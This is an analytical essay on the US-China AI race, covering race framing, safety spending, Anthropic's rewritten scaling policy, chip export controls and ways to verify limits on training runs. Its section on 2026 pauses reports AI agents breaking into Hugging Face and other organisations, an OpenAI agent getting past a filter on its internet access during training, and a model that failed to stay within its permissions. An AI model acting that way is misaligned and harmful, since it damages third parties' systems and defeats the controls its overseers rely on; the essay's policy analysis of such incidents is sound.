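A company can have selfish reasons for saying something true. Chinese laboratories are close behind American ones, and both countries' armies want to use AI. Chinese state media also use the language of a race. Li asked in the Global Times in September 2026 which country had the ticket to the "finals of the AI race", which weakens the claim that only Americans talk this way. However, her article was about electricity and computing services, so it is evidence that Chinese writers see a competition, but not that they see AGI as its goal.

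In *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, a June 2026 Brookings discussion, R. David Edelman of MIT said that some people on both sides sincerely see a race, but that it doesn't drive most American policy. He thinks Americans rely on the idea of a race too much because it is simple. A panel recorded for the Sinica Podcast split over the milder word "rivalry". One answer was that the word is right because both sides believe it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, replied that rivalry "serves specific actors and specific interests".

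These answers are compatible, because the rivalry can be real and also useful to the people who talk about it most. The claim that China is trying to reach superintelligence first would, if true, justify the greatest haste, but it needs evidence beyond the rivalry itself. Arbel and Tokson similarly accept that an American lead is worth having, but think the government should weigh it against other costs and benefits, as it does when it regulates medicines or cars.

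### Can a false belief in a race make itself true?

If the United States acts as though China is racing, China might start to race in response. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition", meaning one that becomes true through the actions it inspires. A simplified version of the arms-race equations of the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson shows when this could happen. Let x be American effort and y Chinese effort. Each country makes some effort a regardless of its rival, and adds a fraction r of what it thinks its rival is doing. The United States always overestimates China by m:

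x = a + r(y + m)

y = a + rx

Solving these equations shows that the American mistake raises China's actual effort by

m × r² / (1 − r²).

Suppose that both countries would settle at 20 if their estimates were correct, but the United States overestimates China by 20:

| How strongly each responds (r) | American effort | Chinese effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 56 |

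If each country matches half of its rival's effort, China ends up a third above its original level. American analysts would correctly observe the increase and might take it as confirmation of the belief. If each matches 80 percent, China's effort rises by 36, which is more than the original mistake. The belief becomes fully self-fulfilling once r, the share each country matches, is above about 0.71. But if China's effort doesn't depend on what the United States does, American talk of a race could waste money.

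In this model, correcting the mistake would bring both countries back to 20. That is too optimistic, because the United States kept building missiles after it learned there was no gap. Chips wear out faster than missile silos, so an AI build-up might be easier to reverse, but published methods and trained engineers would remain.

China has responded to some American actions, such as export controls, which pushed its developers towards Huawei's software. There are also signs that race talk weakens the position of people in China who favour caution. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, and a Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China. That is one person's account, but American language could plausibly affect Chinese policy in this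 way.

But American talk can't be the only cause. China published its 2017 plan before the alarm in Washington began, and it has its own reasons to want AI, including slow growth and an ageing population. The evidence so far doesn't support the claim, often made by defenders of racing, that China would race whatever the United States did. China has reacted to American controls and does not appear to be racing towards superintelligence yet. The evidence also doesn't show that American restraint would keep China from starting, since the United States has not tried it.

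## What race framing has done to safety spending, rules and company pledges

American talk of a race could make AI less safe even if China isn't trying to build superintelligence. Soon after China published its 2017 AI plan, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race, like an actual race, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely.

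If a government believes that the first country to finish wins, it will see any delay as help for its rival, and may see shared safety research the same way. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that a race, or even just talk of one, makes precautions, cooperation and dialogue less likely. Chatham House (2023) describes a subtler effect, in which governments keep their ethical principles but treat them as a way to get ahead. Such a government would have little reason to keep a principle that slowed it down.

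If these warnings are right, race talk should have reduced safety's share of spending, loosened rules and weakened companies' pledges. It should also have damaged cooperation. But the United States and China were still discussing joint safety protocols in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

### How much goes to safety

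The effect on spending is the hardest of these to check because the leading laboratories don't publish comparable figures. To publish them, they would have to agree on what counts as safety spending, since some safety work also makes products more useful.

The available estimates of how much work goes into AI safety are rough and mostly a few years old. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2 percent of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. In a count for LessWrong, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The five big American cloud companies are projected to invest about 6,000 times that amount in 2026, though most of the money will pay for buildings and chips,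 which safety researchers also use.

These numbers show that safety is a small part of AI research, but not that talk of a race made it smaller. The number of safety staff nearly tripled in three years when such talk was common, though their share of all AI work could still have fallen. If a laboratory's budget grows from $1 billion to $10 billion while safety's share drops from 10 to 5 percent, safety spending rises from $100 million to $500 million. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more dangerous the models have become.

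In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It broke that promise and dissolved the team less than a year later, after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had come second to "shiny products", which suggests that the pressure on the company came more from competition for customers than from fear of China.

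Governments have changed the names and tasks of their AI safety institutes. In 2025 Britain's became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant commented that competition can shift the priorities of such bodies and gave the American centre as the example. Another raised their risk scores after reading colleagues' comments, reasoning that competition could lead to catastrophe through corner-cutting and pressure to deploy. Both comments are opinions and don't measure the effect competition has had.

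### China as a reason against rules

The effect on rules is easier to trace because officials and lobbyists often cite China as their reason. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

Opponents of California's SB 1047 used this argument in 2024. The bill would have made companies safety-test powerful models before release. Transformer reports that a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his stated objection was that it targeted the largest and most expensive models instead of the riskiest uses. The lobbying may have influenced him, but his explanation doesn't show that it did.

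President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks then defended the decision by saying the order had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". But six months earlier, the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The platform's passage on AI did not mention China. In this case, the rivalry with China looks more like an extra argument for a decision Republicans had already made.

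The connection was more direct in September 2026. The day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, reporters asked Trump whether it should. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026)). He acknowledged that some regulation might be needed but gave no details. Eleven days later, he said he expected no new guardrails from his summit with Xi Jinping and claimed that China also wanted to leave things as they were, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

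Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) links this to his fear of falling behind China. But in the remarks it quotes, he objects to anything that would "control and stifle" the technology and does not mention the race.

Trump gave another reason in September, that people were warning about "things that won't happen". If he thinks the dangers are imaginary, he would probably oppose strict rules even if China had no AI industry. His statements therefore show that he uses the race to justify his policy, but not that he would choose a different policy without it.

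Talk of a race seems to weaken rules that slow American companies but strengthen rules that slow Chinese ones. Just before Trump left for Shenzhen, his administration tightened the rules on renting advanced American chips to Chinese companies.

Race framing has not stopped American states from regulating their own companies either. California passed SB 53, a narrower law than SB 1047, in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that both laws build on safety frameworks companies had already written, and that SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. Those reports are less demanding than the compulsory testing in SB 1047. Lobbying about China may have helped weaken SB 53, but so may ordinary objections to its cost.

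### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, dropped this general commitment. It explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

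Anthropic now promises to act in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
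| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

The table does not cover a close race against a careless rival, and Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. Danger is also greatest in that case in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The policy does not define how many months make a lead significant, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic was keeping the promises it does make.

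The text of the old commitment was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to cases where another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Before 2026, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but allowed itself to weaken them if others did not follow. Since the 2026 change, it promises less but will do more if others do too, or if it has a clear lead.

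On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the old policy's threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing their own goals. The new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

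A critic could say Anthropic moved a limit because it was about to reach it. According to Williams and Freund's summary, Anthropic replies that burdensome requirements gave it a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, which could make the risk look smaller than it was. The new policy requires a public Risk Report every three to six months, including on internal models that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards.

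Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than maintain a pledge it won't follow. They still think that losing the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. The loss is also hard to reverse, since a pause would have shown the public that a leading developer thought the danger was serious, and a critical report will not attract the same attention.

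This is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety pledge. It is much weaker evidence about talk of a race between states, because the policy's explanation concerns other AI developers, not China. The reasoning is similar, though. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and his company, Anthropic, now promises to delay for safety's sake alone only while it has a significant lead. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. The July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

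### Why companies paused in 2026

Companies then did pause some work during the supposed race. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, said it had halted external tests of the models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

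In September an OpenAI agent got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company also shelved a model planned for October because it had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

Incidents explain the timing of these decisions much better than changes in race talk do. Trump was still saying that the winner of AI would win everything, and Chinese models were still only months behind. A company that put finishing first above everything would have fixed the immediate fault and kept training. But each company paused only part of its work, and only after models had broken into other people's systems. Competition could help explain why nobody paused earlier.

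Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the industry's speed and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Altman and Zuckerberg had both invoked the Chinese threat in Washington in earlier years, so a company that talks of a race does not seem committed to racing regardless of the risks.

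On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. It also omits the coordination on the speed of AI development that Amodei had asked for, so Gan doubts it will slow the race. An auditor might still make it harder for companies to hide shortcuts.

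The accord shows that a government can talk about winning and still ask companies for some safety measures. It also fits Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning, because the government chose the kind of measure least likely to slow anyone down.

### What experiments and polls show

An experiment could isolate the effect of race framing by describing AI as a race to only one of two groups, then asking both about safety rules or budgets. No published study appears to have done this.

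The nearest is a 2019 American survey experiment, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All the respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- **Stay ahead.** The United States should invest heavily in AI to keep its lead over China.
- **Danger.** The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
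- **Common humanity.** The race carries the same risk, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Only the danger article had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 percent. The article about staying ahead changed little, possibly because even the comparison group had just read about an arms race. The survey asked about military investment and cooperation with China, not about regulating companies. Respondents on average weakly favoured both more military AI and more cooperation, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, which suggests that people can support both sides of the argument.

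Fernández Domingos and Han's race game doesn't test the effect of race framing, because all its players were in the same kind of race. The paper does cite earlier experiments in which people took greater risks when more of the reward went to the winner. Calling AI a race could have a similar effect on leaders, because it implies that the winner will get most of the reward. But the experiments changed the real rewards, and leaders may not believe that AI is such a race.

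Polls show that many Americans accept the idea of a race but don't want to give up safety for it. In July 2026, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). They were three times as likely to think China was ahead as to think the United States was, although many were unsure. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's description of a race.

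But when voters had to choose, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that a poll for a coalition of artists and other creative workers also found guardrails more popular than leading China in technology, though the coalition campaigns for such rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in all seven countries it studied preferred safety to innovation.

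The Change Research result is the most useful because the question mentioned China. The prospect of losing the lead did not turn most voters against regulation. It may still have persuaded some, but no comparison group answered the same question without the mention of China, so the number is unknown.

### Separating the story from the rivalry

The effect of race talk on safety is hard to isolate, mainly because such talk usually appears alongside real rivalry and dislike of regulation. A company that fears a competitor has a reason to cut safety work whether or not politicians talk about China. A politician who already opposes regulation can use competition with China as an argument against it. If rivalry and opposition to regulation both grew after 2022, when ChatGPT made AI much more valuable, safety rules could have weakened as race talk increased without one causing the other.

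Officials' private explanations of their decisions would be better evidence than their speeches. If internal records showed that a government had planned a safety requirement and dropped it after a warning about China, the case that race framing affects safety rules would be much stronger. Comparing similar laws could also help if lobbyists had used the Chinese threat against only some of them. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 come close, but SB 53 required less, which could also explain why it succeeded.

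Rivalry can also increase some kinds of safety spending. A laboratory that expects China to steal its models has a strong reason to spend more on security, which also helps safety because a stolen model could end up with people who would remove its safeguards. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched ambitious research projects on security. The American standards centre has tested DeepSeek's models and published their weaknesses, which it might not have done for an ally's models. Companies can also compete on safety, and Anthropic has promised to match a rival's better safeguards in order to encourage this.

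But even security gets lower priority when it would take too much time. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and moved RAND's Security Level 4, a standard designed to stop governments from stealing a model, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. Security against China also addresses only part of the problem. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a foreign spy's help, and stronger protections against theft would not necessarily have stopped them.

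## Compute governance: keeping a lead or agreeing to slow down

Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres, or information about them, to steer AI development. The United States has been far more willing to restrict chips than to regulate the companies that use them. A government can use compute governance to keep a rival behind, and two governments could use it to check that both are slowing down. These aims conflict because a country that fears losing access to chips has a good reason to hide how many it has.

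### Why governments can control chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than the other things an AI developer needs. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to supply. Officials can count chips and compare their speeds. Training sites with tens of thousands of chips are hard to hide because they need large buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of power. Very few companies can make the best chips, so a government that influences Nvidia, TSMC or ASML influences most of the world's supply.

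Control over chips works best against the largest projects and weakens as methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, though with wide uncertainty. At that rate, a developer could match today's performance with an eighth of the compute in two years. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power, so they would exempt ordinary small-scale computing.

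### What the United States restricted

American export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence to sell China chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. Later rules followed a similar pattern:

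| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for fast, well-connected chips and for advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sold the H800 |
| October 2023 | Connection speed no longer counted, so the H800 needed a licence too | Nvidia sold the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 but fast memory |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | China banned exports of several minerals to the United States |
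| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Sales stopped |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, for 15 percent of the revenue | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Few orders |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | China threatened countermeasures |

The decision to allow H200 sales was a sharp reversal, since the chip has about the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 2022 limit. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales in return for 25 percent of the revenue, and the January rule capped the number of chips going to China at half the number sold in the United States. Trump has since suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according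 to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The United States now seems to be trying to keep China a generation or two behind instead of cutting it off.

Until November 2026, US export rules covered where chips went and who bought them, but not who used them. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent restricted chips in other countries (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). Smugglers also brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China.

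The rule that took effect on 19 November covers renting. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Together, these would be about a tenth as fast as the chips that probably trained GPT-4, and would need more than four years for a frontier training run of 10²⁶ calculations. So the limit is low enough to cover any serious attempt to train a frontier model in one place.

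The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre may need a new licence if it starts renting installed chips to Chinese customers. Companies that already do so have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). It also covers models trained abroad for a Chinese company, which should make it harder to repeat the Malaysian arrangement in which engineers planned to carry finished models home.

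Enforcement will depend heavily on data centres identifying their real customers. A Chinese company could use a front company, or perhaps rent just under the limit from several unconnected providers. Splitting its rentals would give it chips for experiments and serving users, but not one large cluster. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The government may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

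### How Beijing replied

China has used its control over minerals in much the same way. In 2023, it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. In December 2024, a day after the American controls on memory, it banned sales of both metals and of antimony to the United States. It later suspended that ban as part of a trade truce, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's commerce ministry had threatened unspecified countermeasures against the new renting rule earlier that month.

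In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had also issued guidance requiring any new data centre with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Sites less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

These orders make it hard to tell how much of China's chip shortage comes from American controls. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A million H200s would provide more compute than Huawei's entire 2026 output. China appears to be accepting less compute now so that its chipmakers have customers.

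### Did the controls slow China?

The best evidence that American export controls constrained Chinese AI developers comes from the developers themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Zhipu reportedly delayed new models after the United States tightened the rules on renting chips. American controls on chipmaking machines and memory are also a large part of why Huawei's output is so far behind Nvidia's.

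Critics of the controls, including Nvidia, reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Trump made a similar point in November, saying that China would make its own chips if the United States refused to sell them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Every large order for Huawei's chips helps the company pay for its next chip. But China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its industrial policy in 2015.

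Both effects are probably real, because refusing to sell chips raises demand for Chinese ones, while refusing to sell chipmaking equipment limits how many chips Chinese factories can make. So far the limit on supply has mattered more. If Chinese factories learn to make good chips and memory without foreign machines, that limit will disappear but the extra demand will remain. The controls would then have delayed China's chip industry and later helped it grow.

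### Time for safety or a faster race

A delay in China's AI progress makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time to work on safety. Trump told reporters in September that the United States led China by at least a year, and perhaps two, but that it was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His estimate is well above the average of seven months in Epoch AI's index. By his estimate, the country could pause for several months and still lead, but he treats the lead as something to preserve. Bessent also calls the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

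The controls also make China more hostile. Its foreign ministry called the renting rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead adds no safety if it raises enmity by the same proportion. Nobody can measure enmity that precisely, but the hostility is easier to see than any benefit to safety, which remains uncertain.

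Still, the controls could make a later agreement easier if they keep the number of chips in China small, because inspectors could check a few large clusters much more easily than many spread across the country. But China would have to reveal its chips first, including smuggled ones, and might fear that the United States would use the list to tighten its controls. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for smuggled chips and a promise about future supplies.

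### How large a secret training run would be

The simplest agreement would limit how much compute a developer may use to train one model. How easily inspectors could detect a violation depends on how many chips it needs. If C is the total number of calculations, s the peak speed of a chip, u the share of that speed it sustains and t the time available, a run needs

N = C / (s × u × t) chips.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Suppose it sustains 40 percent of that for 90 days. The table also gives the power for the computing equipment at the efficiency of Colossus 2 and of Huawei's site at Horinger:

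| Size of run | H100-equivalents | Power with American chips | Power with Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 27 MW | 68 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 270 MW | 680 MW |
| 10²⁸ | 3.2 million | 2.7 GW | 6.8 GW |

Recent frontier training used around 10²⁶ calculations, so to enforce a limit at that level, inspectors would have to find chips that together use less than 3 percent as much power as Colossus 2. A violator who spread the training over a year would need only a quarter as many chips. Inspectors could hardly miss a run of 10²⁸ calculations, but a limit that high would let developers train far larger models than today's. The limit would also have to fall as training methods improve, which would make violations increasingly hard to detect.

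### Four ways to check a limit

A chip registry would record the identity, owner and location of every advanced chip from the factory onwards. It would show who has enough registered chips for a large training run, and inspectors could compare it with what they find on site. It would miss smuggled chips and any that a government secretly made or left off the list. No international registry exists, but parts of one do. Under the November rule, exporters are expected to keep records of data centres' checks on their customers, and Nvidia has developed optional software that helps estimate where a chip is. China would probably distrust American tracking. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a "backdoor", or hidden means of access. Nvidia denied that it did.

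Site inspection would show how many chips a data centre has and how they are connected. The connections matter because a large training run needs far more traffic between chips than serving users does. Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. If a fraction f of the chips at registered sites is missing or misused, and inspectors check n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one is

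1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of chips are missing or misused, checking 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, even among a million. But sampling can't reveal an undeclared site, and counting chips today tells an inspector little about how they were used last month. Inspections could start soon if both governments allowed them, but companies would worry about exposing trade secrets, and governments would worry about military secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, whose work might provide useful experience.

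Satellites can find undeclared sites without anyone's permission. Photographs show new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and thermal images can show whether a site is running. Epoch AI already uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of data centres, including Horinger. Electricity records would be more precise, but getting them requires the host country's cooperation. Neither source shows whether chips are training a model or answering users' questions, and a 27-megawatt cluster inside an ordinary data centre or factory would be easy to overlook. Satellite imaging is the method most ready for use, but it works mainly for very large sites.

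Records of what chips computed would provide the most direct evidence. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how this could work. During training, each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the model's parameters. The developer keeps a record of its data, code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, then rerun parts of the training from the developer's record to check that the fingerprints match. A developer that had secretly trained a larger model could not account for some of the fingerprints.

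The method needs chips that their owners can't tamper with, and a trusted place to rerun the training without exposing the model. It would also miss chips outside the registry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding monitoring devices outside the chips and protecting whistleblowers, so that a cheat would have to defeat several independent checks. But many of these technologies do not exist yet or are untested against a government determined to break them, so they could not support a treaty signed today.

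### How abundance makes checking harder

Plenty of electricity would help a cheat hide, but plenty of chips would help much more. A secret run on Huawei chips would draw about 68 megawatts, too little to detect in national electricity figures, since Chinese data centres together drew an average of 19 gigawatts in 2025. Weaker chips make a secret site easier to spot because it needs more power, but better Chinese chips would remove that advantage.

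The larger problem is counting errors, which matter more as the total grows. Suppose inspectors can count a country's new chips to within 5 percent:

- **Huawei's 2026 output:** the error is 44,000 H100-equivalents, enough for one run of 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days.
- **Huawei's 2030 output, in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory:** 600,000 to 900,000, enough for 19 to 28 runs.
- **Nvidia's 2026 output:** 1.15 million, enough for about 36 runs.

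China would therefore find checking harder at present, because the United States has so many more chips. American uncertainty about China's chips is also large. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 40 such runs. Chinese chip production would increase this uncertainty, because the United States can learn something about Chinese purchases from Nvidia's sales but has no similar access to Huawei's. Inspectors at chip and memory factories could remove much of the uncertainty about future chips, but not about those already made.

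An agreement could also limit chip production. Gan's model of a pause suggests that without such a limit, growing stocks of compute would let a party that cheated catch up faster each year. But the limit would affect everyone who uses AI, including hospitals and factories not involved in frontier training, so governments would find it much harder to accept.

### What nuclear arms control could count

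Nuclear treaties succeeded partly because negotiators chose to limit things they could count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, since satellites could see silos but not the warheads inside missiles. The United States could still triple the warheads in a silo without breaking the limit, because its new Minuteman III missile carried three. A limit on chips would leave a similar gap, because better methods let a developer get more from the same number of chips.

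Later treaties allowed inspectors to see more. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side station inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Monitoring the gates of chip factories would be fairly similar to the 1987 arrangement. Inspectors can count chips more easily than warheads, because a chip doesn't have to be hidden inside a missile and its design is less sensitive.

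Nuclear material is a better comparison for the problem of abundance. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that separates eight tonnes a year and measures it to within 1 percent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore supplement the accounts with cameras, seals and surprise visits. AI has no agreed equivalent of the eight kilograms, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and the amount keeps falling. However, hidden chips become outdated within a few years, while plutonium stays usable for decades.

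Cheating could also bring larger rewards. If Aschenbrenner is right that a secret breach could be decisive, an AI treaty would need more reliable checks than nuclear treaties did, but the checks now available are weaker. If rivals usually catch up within months, occasional cheating would matter much less and imperfect checks could be enough.

Even things that are easy to count are counted only if governments want to count them. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. When Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

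### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and China held their first AI dialogue of the year in September, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At Xi's summit with Trump in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Neither the agreement's list of outcomes nor later statements define what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to report.

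People have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline gave leaders a way to keep a misunderstanding from becoming a war, but it didn't limit any weapons. The first treaty limiting missile launchers came nine years later. An AI channel could be similarly useful if, for example, an American company's agents broke into Chinese systems without anyone ordering them to, but it wouldn't reveal a secret training run.

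Bessent said in November that he also expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet. This could help safety without any inspections. But Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had already written that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

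Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced the renting rule. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding covers more kinds of force. But it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

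The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. In September he had said he expected none, so his public position had changed, but he gave no details or date. A promise between two countries is consistent with his opposition to "globalist" regulation, so it doesn't mean he has accepted international inspections.

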